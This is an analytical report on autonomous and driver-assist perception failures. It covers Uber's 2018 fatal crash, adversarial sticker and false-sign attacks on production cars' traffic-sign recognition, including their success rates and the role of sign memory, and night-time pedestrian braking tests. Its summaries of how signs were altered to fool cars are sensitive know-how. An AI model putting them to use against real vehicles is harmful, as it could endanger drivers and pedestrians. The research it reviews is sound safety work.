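Uber's car did not brake hard. To avoid sudden braking for false alarms, Uber had programmed the software to wait one second in an emergency while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. After that, the software would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact speed. By then hard braking could not prevent it, so 0.2 seconds before impact the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually. The operator had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the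 crash or make it less severe.

Braking late can help more with a pedestrian than with a stop sign. A car that crosses the stop line at 10 mph has still broken the law, but hitting a pedestrian at 10 mph is much less dangerous than at 39 mph. Slowing down may also give the pedestrian time to get out of the way.

Volvo's emergency braking might have achieved this, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact. In 17 variations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. But the simulation assumed ideal sensors, so it tested the braking more than the perception. The British organisation Thatcham Research also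 recreated the crash on a track, using a standard XC90 and a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

Uber changed its software after the crash. The new version kept using an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, accounted for jaywalkers and no longer waited a second before braking. It could also brake to reduce the severity of a crash and increase its braking four times as fast as before. Uber told investigators that these changes had not increased hard braking for false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

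Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. According to the company, this version correctly classified the woman when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact. It predicted that she would cross the car's path and began braking more than four seconds before impact. Because Uber had changed so much at once, the result doesn't show whether keeping her earlier positions alone would have saved her.

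## Do published attacks on sign recognition work on cars on sale?

Outsiders can test traffic-sign recognition more easily than most perception functions. Many cars show the driver the speed limit or stop sign that the camera software has recognised, so researchers can put up an altered sign, drive past it and watch the dashboard. An attack works if the car fails to show a sign that is there (a hiding attack) or shows one that isn't (a false-sign attack).

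### Early demonstrations on single systems

For *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues at Harman, a supplier of car electronics, drove a production car past altered speed-limit signs. They had expected fewer than 5% of the signs that fooled their own network to fool the car's software too, but found that such signs could fool it consistently.

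Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes tests on a Tesla Model S 75 with Autopilot hardware 2.5 and software version 2018.6.1. The researchers attacked the car's automatic wipers and lane recognition, not its sign recognition. To make the car miss a real lane line, they needed patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. But a few small stickers were enough to make it detect a lane that didn't exist, which led it towards oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a real-world concern because drivers can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to.

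In February 2020, the security company McAfee reported tests on a 2016 Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both had Tesla's first Autopilot hardware, which used a camera system and EyeQ3 chip from the supplier Mobileye. A small piece of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the software read it as 85 mph. On one car, the driver could set the cruise control to the displayed limit, and the car began to accelerate towards 85 before the tester braked. This is one of the few sign attacks that changed how a production car drove.

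McAfee's researchers began with several stickers computed using a public network, then removed them one by one until only the tape was left. The car may therefore have misread a digit without sharing any particular weakness with that network. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera did not appear to make the error, though McAfee describes this testing as very limited. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's systems in 2016, according to Fortune (2020), so the finding already concerned old hardware when it was published.

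Other researchers also tested one system each. In *The Translucent Patch* (2020), a coloured film over the front camera of a Tesla Model X hid a stop sign from the system. In *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021), a Mobileye 630 PRO, a unit that owners can add to an existing car, reported a traffic sign that a drone had projected. Jia, Lu and colleagues found in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) that an unnamed new car did not display altered speed-limit signs. These tests show that production systems can fail, but testing one system can't show how common a failure is.

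### Thirty combinations on four recent cars

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) is the first comparison of several current models. The team borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. To protect the manufacturers, they don't say which four of these five models they tested: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

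Car 2 recognizes both stop signs and speed limit signs, car 1 only stop signs, and cars 3 and 4 only speed limit signs, which gave the researchers five functions to attack. They chose RP2, SIB and FTE (the attack by Jia and colleagues), three published hiding attacks that had already worked on more than one public detector. They computed each attack on two public surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. This gave six patterns, and so 30 combinations of pattern and function.

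None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks with the teams' advice. They checked the rebuilt attacks on the surrogates from the original papers. The success rates were 60.5% for RP2 (63.5% in the original paper), 84.5% for SIB (60.5%) and 98.7% for FTE (98.8%). Errors in rebuilding the attacks are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for failures on the cars, although only the FTE check used one of the two surrogates from the car tests.

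The researchers ran the tests on the empty roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Each run started about 50 metres from a stop sign or a 25 mph sign, and the car approached at 5 mph, the site's speed limit. The researchers made three runs for each combination. They counted an attack as successful if the car did not display the speed limit when it passed the sign, or did not display the stop sign before passing it. All four cars displayed the unaltered signs in every run.

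Two of the 30 combinations worked. RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5 each hid the stop sign from car 2 in all three runs. The other 28 failed in every run, though three runs are too few to rule out an occasional success. FTE failed on all four cars, although Jia and colleagues reported that it worked on the car they tested.

Both successful attacks on car 2 depended on the surrogate, the public detector used to compute the attack. RP2 failed when computed on YOLOv5 instead of Faster R-CNN, and SIB failed when computed on Faster R-CNN instead of YOLOv5. Neither detector was consistently the better stand-in for the car's own software, so testing only one would have missed one of the two successes.

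The overall success rate of 6.67% is a fair measure of how often a given pattern works on a given car, but an attacker who can rent the target model needs only one pattern that works. By that standard, one of the five functions was vulnerable, and it failed reliably.

In the original papers, the three attacks succeeded against other detectors 51.6% of the time on average. That figure is not directly comparable with 6.67%, because the original rates are mostly shares of video frames in which a public detector missed the sign, while the new rate is a share of complete approaches by a car. The highest original rate, 89.8% for FTE, is an average over four public detectors that Jia and colleagues had trained on the same collection of signs as their surrogate, whereas a carmaker's training images would differ more from the surrogate's.

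The researchers recorded only what the dashboards displayed, so the tests don't show whether any car would have braked or driven differently. UC Irvine (2025), the team's university, nevertheless announced the study under a headline about "Consumer Driverless Vehicle Safety Deficiencies" and warned of unintended emergency braking and speeding. None of the five candidate cars is driverless, and the announcement leaves out the 28 combinations that failed.

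### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues then investigated why so few attacks had worked. They showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign and waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds. Then they drove the car past where the sign had been.

Cars 2, 3 and 4 retained the sign in every run. The speed limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot, and car 2 displayed the stop sign until it had passed that spot. Car 1 never retained the stop sign. The signs can't have come from a digital map, because the researchers had put them up temporarily on a roof.

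This memory lasts far longer than ordinary tracking. The trackers in the simulated stop-sign study dropped an object after at most two seconds without a detection, while three of these cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute. They deleted it when they passed its position, not after a set time. The design makes sense for speed limits, because a new limit applies only from the sign onwards and the car has to store it until then.

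Hiding a sign is harder when the car keeps recognised signs in memory, because the pattern has to work during the whole approach. The same memory makes it easier to get the car to register a false sign, since the pattern has to work only once.

Wang and colleagues express this in two formulas. They divide the approach into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If an attack has a probability *x* of working in each segment, its probability of working overall is

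- *x*ᵐ for hiding a real sign
- 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵐ for showing a false one.

With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, a hiding attack succeeds in about 3% of approaches and a false-sign attack in about 97%. Averaged over frames, both attacks would score 50%.

The number of segments depends on the car's speed:

*m* = *d* / (*v t*),

where *d* is the distance at which the software can first recognise the sign, *v* is the speed and *t* is the time it needs to memorise the sign. Suppose *d* is 30 metres and *t* is one second. Then *m* is about 2.2 at 30 mph and 13.4 at 5 mph. A pattern that works 90% of the time in each segment would hide the sign in 79% of approaches at 30 mph, but in only 24% at 5 mph. If the formula is right, the slow tests on the roof were harder for hiding attacks than ordinary driving would be.

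The formulas also assume that the segments are independent, the same assumption that made ten missed detections in a row look almost impossible in the earlier example. If a pattern instead fools the car in every segment or in none, perhaps because of the light that day, then *x* = 0.5 gives 50% for both kinds of attack. On real approaches to a sign, the segments are probably partly dependent.

### Old attacks with new scores

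Wang and colleagues used the formulas to recalculate how often the three hiding attacks would succeed. They printed altered stop signs, measured outdoors how often public detectors missed them at distances up to 30 metres, and calculated how often a car with sign memory would miss the sign completely. They averaged the results over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and, because they didn't know the true memorising time, over times from 0.05 to 1 second.

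The table compares the share of frames in which each attack worked with the calculated share of approaches. The "other detectors" are six public models that the attack was not designed for.

| Attack | Own surrogate, frames | Own surrogate, approaches | Other detectors, frames | Other detectors, approaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
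| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

A hiding attack can fail if it is weak over even one part of the car's approach to the sign. FTE hid the sign from its own surrogate model in 88.9% of frames within 5 metres, but in only 3.1% of frames between 15 and 20 metres. A car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly detect and store the sign at that longer range, so hiding it at close range would no longer matter.

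RP2 and FTE even score lower on their own surrogates than on other detectors. This is probably partly because the scores are averaged over six detectors, so a pattern that completely fools one raises the average even if it fails on the rest. The same may have happened on the cars, where two patterns worked perfectly on one function and the others did not work at all.

### Does memory explain why the attacks failed?

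The average for other detectors in the table is 12.6%, not far from the 6.67% on the cars. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that memory may be a major factor, but the agreement is weak evidence. The 12.6% applies to speeds of 25 to 35 mph, and the formula gives a lower figure at 5 mph. The 6.67% comes from only two successes, both against one car.

The results for individual cars fit the explanation badly.

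| Car | Sign | Remembers the sign? | Patterns that hid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| 2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| 2 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 3 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| 4 | 25 mph | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Memory does not explain these results. Car 1 resisted all six patterns, although it should have been the easiest to fool if memory defeated the attacks. Car 2, the only car that the researchers fooled, has a memory that stores both stop signs and speed-limit signs, yet it missed altered stop signs and not altered speed-limit signs.

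Car 1 is a slightly less clear counterexample because of the scoring rule. An attack on a stop sign apparently counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign at any time before passing it, so the attack would have failed after even a brief display, although car 1 forgets signs. But the rule doesn't help explain car 2, which has a memory and still missed the sign in all six runs.

Using the same 30 metres and one second as before, the formula gives three successes in a row on car 2 a 50% chance only if each pattern has about a 98% chance of working in each segment. Either the patterns fooled car 2's software almost every time, at every distance, or success in one segment made success in the next much more likely.

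Sign memory probably defeats some attacks that work during only part of a car's approach to the sign. But the differences between the cars must have other causes, most obviously that each car has its own detector. Public detectors have no sign memory, yet a pattern that fools one often fails to fool another, as in *SwitchPatch*.

Wang and colleagues suggest several reasons why car 2 was so vulnerable. Its manufacturer may have set a high confidence threshold to avoid false alarms, so a pattern would only have to lower a sign's score a little for the car to miss it. The manufacturer may also use an older network, because new designs take years to reach production cars, or it may have tuned the software differently for different signs.

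The type of sign could also matter. Attacks worked in two of the 12 combinations with stop signs and none of the 18 with speed-limit signs. That difference could easily be chance. If the two successes had fallen at random among the 30 combinations, both would have been on stop signs about 15% of the time. The surrogates were also trained differently, since the researchers used ready-made detectors for stop signs but trained their own for speed limits.

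Because the software is closed, the tests can't distinguish between these explanations. They show that car 2's sign recognition failed on a pattern from research, but not that its detector shares a particular weakness with Faster R-CNN or YOLOv5.

### How many cars do the results represent?

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They divided the combined sales of the five candidate brands, about 4.4 million vehicles, by their upper estimate for all vehicles with the function, just over 13 million.

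But they tested only four of those brands. The share drops to about 19% if the untested brand is Toyota and to about 30% if it is Mazda, and readers can't tell which figure is right without knowing the brand.

A larger problem is that the estimate treats one model as representative of its whole brand. A manufacturer may use different cameras or software in different models, and may change them between model years. McAfee's results for two generations of Mobileye cameras suggest how much such a change can matter. "At least" is therefore wrong, since the results might not apply even to all cars of the tested brands.

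The share is also the same for both kinds of sign, although only two of the four cars read stop signs. The finding that a published attack can reliably hide a stop sign from a current car comes from a single model. It shows that this can happen but gives almost no information about how many other models share the weakness.

### False signs on production cars

If most cars remember signs, false-sign attacks should carry over to them more easily than hiding attacks. Wang said in UC Irvine's announcement that memory makes it "much easier than we expected" to fake a stop sign. He was relying on the formulas and on measurements with public detectors, because the commercial tests covered only hiding attacks.

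Those measurements included a false stop sign made with SIB. Frame by frame, it worked less often than the SIB hiding attack. With memory taken into account, the order reversed:

| SIB attack | Own surrogate, approaches | Other detectors, approaches |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a stop sign | 45.1% | 12.4% |
| Showing a false one | 87.6% | 64.2% |

The figures from Jia and colleagues show the same reversal. On the four public detectors, their hiding attack worked in 89.8% of frames on average and their false-sign attack in 28.6%. If those averages held in each of five segments of an approach, the hiding attack would succeed in 58% of approaches and the false-sign attack in 81%.

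Memory also makes some refinements almost pointless. One design meant to make false signs work over a wider range of distances raised the share of frames in which an RP2 false sign succeeded from under 70% to over 80%. The calculated success rate per approach rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already worked at least once in nearly every approach.

A later test on production cars fits the prediction. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed pictures that look like artwork or advertising to most people but that detectors recognise as traffic signs. When they showed such pictures to volunteers, only 21% took them for real signs.

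The researchers used two cars from unnamed leading brands. One set of pictures imitated a 5 km/h speed limit sign, and another, tested on one of the cars, imitated a "Children Crossing" sign. They placed the pictures in front of the car or to the side on a sunny afternoon and drove past ten times in each arrangement. After every pass they moved the car away to clear the sign from its memory. The false sign appeared on the car's display in 97% of passes.

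That is far above the 6.67% for hiding attacks, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of memory, because the two teams tested different patterns and probably different cars. The newer patterns were also much stronger. In sunshine, the false speed limit fooled YOLOv5, the surrogate, in 97.7% of frames, and in a separate comparison it fooled Faster R-CNN in 84%. A pattern that strong would succeed in most approaches even on a car without memory. To isolate the effect of memory, researchers would have to test hiding and false-sign patterns of similar strength on the same cars.

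Ma and colleagues also don't report driving the cars past ordinary posters, so their test doesn't show how often these cars would display a false sign after passing a real advertisement. They acknowledge that results from two cars and two types of sign may not apply to other vehicles. At night, their false stop sign fooled YOLOv5 in only 47.8% of frames. They argue that memory could still raise its success rate to 100%, but they didn't test this on a production car.

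Like Wang's team, they watched the production cars' displays and didn't test whether the cars slowed down. They tested driving behaviour only in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. The formula with memory gives SIB's false stop sign a high score, but that sign never made the simulated car stop, because the car recognised it only at close range, too late to affect its decision. The formula counts a false sign as a success wherever the car first recognises it. This suits a speed-limit display but overstates the danger of a false stop sign that works only in the last few metres.

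Some newer attacks have not yet been tested on a production car. The infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* fooled many of 12 public models at distances up to 20 metres. Its developers expect it to work on other models too, but their evidence comes from public software and cameras without an infrared filter.

The formulas don't cover attacks that turn one sign into another, such as McAfee's change from 35 to 85 mph. If the car replaces earlier readings of a sign with later ones, a pattern that works only at close range could be enough, but if it keeps its first reading, the pattern has to work from far away. Wang and colleagues did not test which reading the cars keep.

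Memorising signs creates a trade-off for carmakers. They could require the software to detect a sign for longer before memorising it, which would give a false sign fewer chances to succeed. If this cut the number of segments from five to two, a false sign with a 50% chance in each would succeed in 75% of approaches instead of 97%. But a hiding attack with the same chance in each segment would succeed in 25% of approaches instead of 3%. The longer check would also do little against a picture that fools the detector in nearly every frame.

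## Do production cars fail in darkness and with unusual clothing?

Emergency braking tests can show more than the dashboard tests of sign recognition because they measure whether the car stops. Since 2019, American testers have repeatedly driven production cars at pedestrian dummies in the dark. Many of the cars hit the dummy, but a few stopped almost every time.

### How a braking test works

A closed-course test is a repeatable test of a real vehicle on a track. The American Automobile Association (AAA), a motoring organisation, describes a typical one in detail in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025).

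The dummy is the size of an average man, about 1.8 metres tall, and has moving legs. A low robotic platform carries it across the road at 5 km/h, a walking pace. The car approaches at 40 km/h on dry asphalt, with its low beams on and no street lighting. The testers time the dummy so that the middle of the bumper will hit it if the car doesn't slow down.

The dummy starts 4 metres from the centre of the car's path about 3.6 seconds before impact, when the car is 40 metres away. With the 0.3-second delay and 7 m/s² braking used earlier, the car needs 12 metres to stop, so its software has about 2.5 seconds to detect the dummy and predict that it will cross the car's path.

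The driver holds the accelerator steady until the car gives a collision warning, then lifts off within half a second and never touches the brake. The testers repeat any run in which the car's speed or the dummy's path is slightly off, and they need at least five valid runs in each condition.

IIHS uses a similar method for the night ratings it introduced in August 2022. The track must be darker than 1 lux, about the light of a full moon. Besides the crossing test, IIHS runs one at 25 and 37 mph with the adult dummy at the edge of the lane, as if walking along the road. It runs separate trials with high and low beams and adjusts the score for cars with high beam assist, which turns on the high beams when no other vehicles are nearby.

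A car's result depends on what the test measures. A car that slows from 40 to 2 km/h before touching the dummy fails a test that counts collisions, but earns nearly full marks in one that scores speed reduction, as IIHS's does.

### Three cars and four outfits

Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, tested whether brighter clothes or street lighting would help. They drove a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester toward an adult dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black clothes, white clothes, black clothes with a reflective jacket, or black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, similar to those on road workers' clothing. Light towers added 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crosswalk; 20 lux is the US federal recommendation.

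The CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the CX-5 in 88% and the Forester in 2%. The Forester's 2% was a single collision, so each car was tested about 50 times, or roughly four times in each condition.

The table shows how much the CR-V and CX-5 slowed on average with low beams, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025).

| Outfit | CR-V, unlit | CR-V, 10 lux | CR-V, 20 lux | CX-5, unlit | CX-5, 10 lux | CX-5, 20 lux |
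|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The CX-5 hit the dummy slightly more often than the CR-V, but it slowed about twice as much on average across all conditions. It would therefore probably injure people less severely, so the collision rates alone are misleading.

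On an unlit road, the CR-V would hit a man in a dark coat at full speed, the CX-5 would hit him at about 28 km/h, and the Forester would stop. A white coat would make no difference with the CR-V and little with the CX-5. Under the brightest street lighting, the CX-5 did much better when the pedestrian wore black than when he wore white.

### Too little light or poor software?

Kidd and Spivey conclude that the cars' hardware may be insufficient, or that their detection algorithms may be too "brittle" to handle how differently pedestrians can look at night. Their results point to both problems.

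With the dummy in black on the unlit track, switching from low to high beams raised the CR-V's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the CX-5's from 30% to 68%. The cars, software and clothing stayed the same, so a lack of light must have caused part of the failure. In the larger IIHS analysis mentioned earlier, *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, the systems on average braked early enough to avoid the dummy at up to 67 km/h by day or with high beams at night, but only up to 49 km/h with low beams at night.

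Those speeds are probably too favourable, because the researchers excluded trials in which the car did not brake automatically. This would have excluded the CR-V's complete failures.

A lack of light can't explain the failures with reflective clothing, since reflectors return far more of the headlight beam to the car than black cotton does. At 10 lux, the CR-V slowed by 95% for the white outfit but didn't slow at all for the reflective jacket. The reflectors may have been too bright for the camera's exposure, or the software may have been trained on too few pictures of people wearing them. IIHS says it isn't clear which systems besides Honda's and Mazda's have this problem, or why.

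Some of the differences may also be due to chance. The CR-V slowed less for the white outfit when the lighting increased from 10 to 20 lux, but with only about four runs per condition, one or two bad runs could explain that. The result for the strips is more convincing, because neither car slowed for them under any lighting.

The type of sensor doesn't explain the differences well. In IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022), eight small SUVs repeated the daytime tests in full darkness. The only one with radar alone, a Volkswagen Taos, did about equally well by day and in the dark, as expected, since radar doesn't need light. But it was also the worst of the eight by day. The two best in the dark, a Toyota C-HR and a Ford Bronco Sport, combined a camera with radar, but three others with the same combination did no better than the two camera-only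 cars.

One of those camera-only cars was a 2019 Subaru Forester. If the 2023 Forester also relied on cameras alone, as Subaru's systems generally did, then a car can stop for a man in black at 40 km/h without radar or lidar.

Headlights don't explain the differences between models either. The two cars that did worst with low beams, the CR-V and the Volvo XC40, had headlights that IIHS rated good, while the C-HR did best even when fitted with poor ones. More light helps a given car, but differences in software can outweigh differences in headlights.

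### Four cars in 2019 and 2025

AAA's 2025 study shows how much night braking has changed. In 2019, AAA tested a Honda Accord, Toyota Camry, Chevrolet Malibu and Tesla Model 3 four times each at night, and none gave a warning or braked in any of the 16 runs. For the 2025 study, it repeated the same crossing test with a 2024 Accord and 2025 versions of the other three cars.

It also repeated the test by day and with the dummy in high-visibility clothing (a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material). The table shows how many times each newer car avoided the dummy in five runs.

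| Car | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Accord | 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Malibu | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

The improvement from 0% to 60% at night is too large to be chance, but it applies to four models, and the Camry and the Model 3 account for nine of the twelve successes. Night performance also still varies from run to run. In five runs at the same speed, in the same light and with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Accord twice stopped with more than a metre to spare, twice hit the dummy at full speed without warning, and once hit it at 17.5 km/h. A confidence score for the dummy close to the detector's threshold could explain this variation, but AAA could not see the scores.

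On average, high-visibility clothing made almost no difference at night across the four cars, but the Accord went from responding in three of five runs without it to none with it. Chance alone would produce a drop that large about 8% of the time. A real effect is more believable because a different team found that another Honda, the CR-V, never slowed for reflective clothing. The Malibu's improvement from one success to three is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about a quarter of the time.

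The Model 3's results depend partly on how the test driver reacted. At night, the car warned the driver at an average of about 25 metres from the dummy, and when the driver lifted off the accelerator, regenerative braking (using the motor to recover energy) began to slow the car. Automatic braking did not start until the car was about 3 metres away. If a distracted driver had kept a foot on the accelerator, the car might have hit the dummy, or the system might have braked earlier.

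In daylight, with the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Model 3 never braked automatically. AAA says regenerative braking was enough to avoid impact, but the car hit the dummy in two of the five runs, at about 26 km/h. In the other three, the car missed the dummy by about 20 centimetres. It was slowing too gently to stop in time, so the dummy must have walked clear.

### Fewer crashes, except on unlit roads

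Track tests can't show how many crashes a system prevents, because in real traffic the driver usually brakes too. *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) compared police-reported crashes of cars with and without the system. Cicchino chose models from 2017 to 2020 on which the system was optional, so that the two groups were otherwise nearly identical. IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), attached the full paper to their *Petition for Rulemaking* (2022), which asked NHTSA to require automatic braking that works in the dark.

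Cicchino found 24 pedestrian crashes per 100,000 insured vehicle years for cars with the system and 42 for cars without it, a difference of 42%. After she adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the state, the year, the model and the headlights, the difference was 27%.

Insurance records don't show how much a car travels on dark roads, so she also compared pedestrian crashes with crashes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind. Pedestrian braking should hardly affect how often a car is hit from behind, so those crashes show roughly how much cars with and without the system are on the road. To use invented numbers, if cars with the system had 20 pedestrian crashes for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, and cars without it had 30, the system would appear to prevent a third of pedestrian crashes. The same comparison can be made separately for each kind of lighting.

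| Lighting | Change in odds of a pedestrian crash | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | −32% | −49% to −9% |
| Street lighting, dawn or dusk | −33% | −56% to +1% |
| Dark, no street lighting | +32% | −25% to +133% |

The common statement that these systems make no difference on unlit roads comes from the last row. That result rests on about 70 crashes, and its interval includes both a 25% reduction and a doubling. But the difference between the results for daylight and unlit roads is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.03). The study is therefore good evidence that the systems worked less well on unlit roads than in daylight, but not that they had no effect there.

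The main confounder is that pedestrian braking often came with more expensive versions of a model, whose owners may drive in different places or at different times. More than 70% of the crashed cars with pedestrian braking also had high beam assist, compared with fewer than half of those without. High beam assist should have made the cars with pedestrian braking look safer in the dark, so it can't explain the lack of benefit on unlit roads, but it may have inflated the benefit on lit ones.

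Traffic also tends to be faster on unlit roads. Cicchino adjusted for speed limits but didn't know the cars' actual speeds. She found no benefit on roads with limits of 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. When she excluded those crashes and the ones on unlit roads, the estimated reduction rose from about 26% to between 45% and 49%.

The results also depend heavily on two makes. Hondas and Subarus account for 69% of the 1,483 pedestrian crashes.

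### Do newer crash data show the same gap?

Larger studies have found smaller benefits. MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* reports that cars with pedestrian braking had 9% fewer frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, runs PARTS, the partnership between carmakers and NHTSA that supplied the data. U.S. DOT's *Swedish Study Found Automatic Emergency Braking (AEB) Systems Reduced Crash Risk* (2024) reports that systems that detect pedestrians reduced crash risk by 8% in Sweden.

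PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examined whether the effectiveness of pedestrian braking depends on the conditions of a crash. It covers 7,447 crashes between 2016 and 2023 in which a car from model years 2015 to 2023 injured or killed a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user. It looked at what share of the crashed cars had pedestrian braking, but did not estimate how many crashes the systems prevent. If the systems work by day but not in the dark, that share should be higher for crashes in the dark.

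Lighting made no statistically significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with a gap as large as Cicchino's. Suppose half of all cars have the system and crashes are spread across lighting conditions as in her study. If the system prevented 32% of crashes by day and none on unlit roads, equipped cars would make up 40% of the cars in daytime crashes and 50% of those in unlit ones, a difference that an analysis of more than 7,000 crashes would almost certainly detect. If it prevented only 10% by day, the shares would be 47% and 50%, and the analysis could easily miss the difference.

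So either newer cars brake better in the dark, or the systems prevent fewer daytime crashes than Cicchino estimated. The overall reductions of 8% and 9% support the second explanation. But PARTS did not account for improvements between model years and could not tell whether a car's system was switched on. Its figures also include cyclists, whom some pedestrian systems may not detect.

PARTS found that cars with the system were over-represented in crashes with pedestrians aged 15 to 19 and 65 or older. It did not report the same for younger children, whom public detectors miss most often. This is only weakly reassuring, because PARTS had no comparison group for pedestrians' ages.

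### Do track tests and crash records agree?

Production cars built up to about 2020 mostly do fail in these conditions. The 2019 cars that AAA tested never responded at night, and most of the SUVs that IIHS tested in 2022 did worse in the dark than by day. The 2020 Honda CR-V was one of the two worst with low beams, and Honda was the most common make in Cicchino's study.

The agreement is weaker for lit streets. Cicchino found about the same benefit on them as in daylight, but under 10 lux the 2023 CR-V slowed by only 9% for the dummy in black and the CX-5 by 31%. High beam assist may have inflated her figure, and her category also includes dawn and dusk, when there is more light. Drivers also matter, because a warning that comes too late for the car to stop by itself may still help a driver who is already reacting.

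PARTS' crash data end in September 2023, and the Australian and New Zealand data that Keall and Newstead (2026) analysed end in the same year. AAA tested cars from 2024 and 2025, so no crash study has yet shown whether the improvement it measured on the track also occurs on the road. None of the crash studies recorded what the pedestrians were wearing.

The evidence is fairly strong that failures in the dark carry over from research to production cars. Public camera detectors get worse in the dark, and so do many production cars. The high-beam tests also suggest the reason is the same, because adding light restored much of the braking. But the size of the effect doesn't carry over, since the Forester and the Camry hardly got worse.

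Testers found the reflective-clothing failure in production cars, not in published detectors, and nobody outside the companies knows the cause. The research on dark clothing would not have predicted it.

### How a track differs from a road

The dummy in these tests crosses an empty road on a straight path. In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues used German and Swedish crash data to check how realistic this is. The crossing path is a sensible choice because it accounted for 52% to 69% of crashes between cars and pedestrians, depending on the dataset, and for 63% to 82% of deaths. The test speed is also realistic for Germany, where cars in such crashes averaged about 37 to 44 km/h two seconds before impact.

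The empty road in these tests is less realistic. Petersson and colleagues examined 33 crashes of Volvos with systems for detecting pedestrians or cyclists. In 32 of them, posts, fences or other clutter stood near the pedestrian, and in 10 something blocked the view. Posts stand beside most streets, so their presence doesn't show that they contributed to the crashes. But a car that brakes for a dummy on bare asphalt may do worse when its detector has to distinguish a person from a row of poles.

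Real pedestrians also move less predictably than the dummy. At a crossing in Stockholm, they tended to slow down as they approached and speed up just before stepping into the road. At another in Norway, many cut across at an angle. In the reconstructed German crashes, pedestrians moved at about 7 km/h on average, faster than AAA's dummy. At that speed, a person covers the last 3 metres in about 1.5 seconds instead of 2.2, which leaves the car less time to respond.

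In the United States, car speed is the bigger problem. According to Cicchino's paper, more than 60% of pedestrian deaths in 2019 were on roads with speed limits of at least 40 mph (64 km/h). IIHS's crossing test only goes up to 25 mph, and its other night test up to 37 mph. A car could therefore get the top rating without being tested at the speeds most common in fatal crashes. The tests also use dry roads and leave out fog and oncoming glare, which feature in several crash investigations.

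Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, began adding variety to its existing tests in 2026 by changing one condition at a time, for example by adding clutter. Petersson and colleagues, who supplied proposals for this change, warn that tests must also check for unnecessary braking. Otherwise, a manufacturer could pass by making the system brake at every doubtful shape beside the road.

### Did night ratings change what carmakers built?

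In IIHS's first night ratings, only 4 of 23 vehicles earned the top rating, superior, and 4 got no credit. In daylight, 19 of the same vehicles had one of the two highest ratings. IIHS announced that it would require a good result at night for its Top Safety Pick+ award starting in 2023.

IIHS's daytime ratings suggest that ratings can push carmakers to improve pedestrian braking. When IIHS first made the feature a condition for its awards in 2019, three in five of the vehicles it tested offered it. Two years later, nearly nine in ten did, and the share with a superior rating had risen from one in five to almost half, though carmakers may have been planning some of these improvements anyway.

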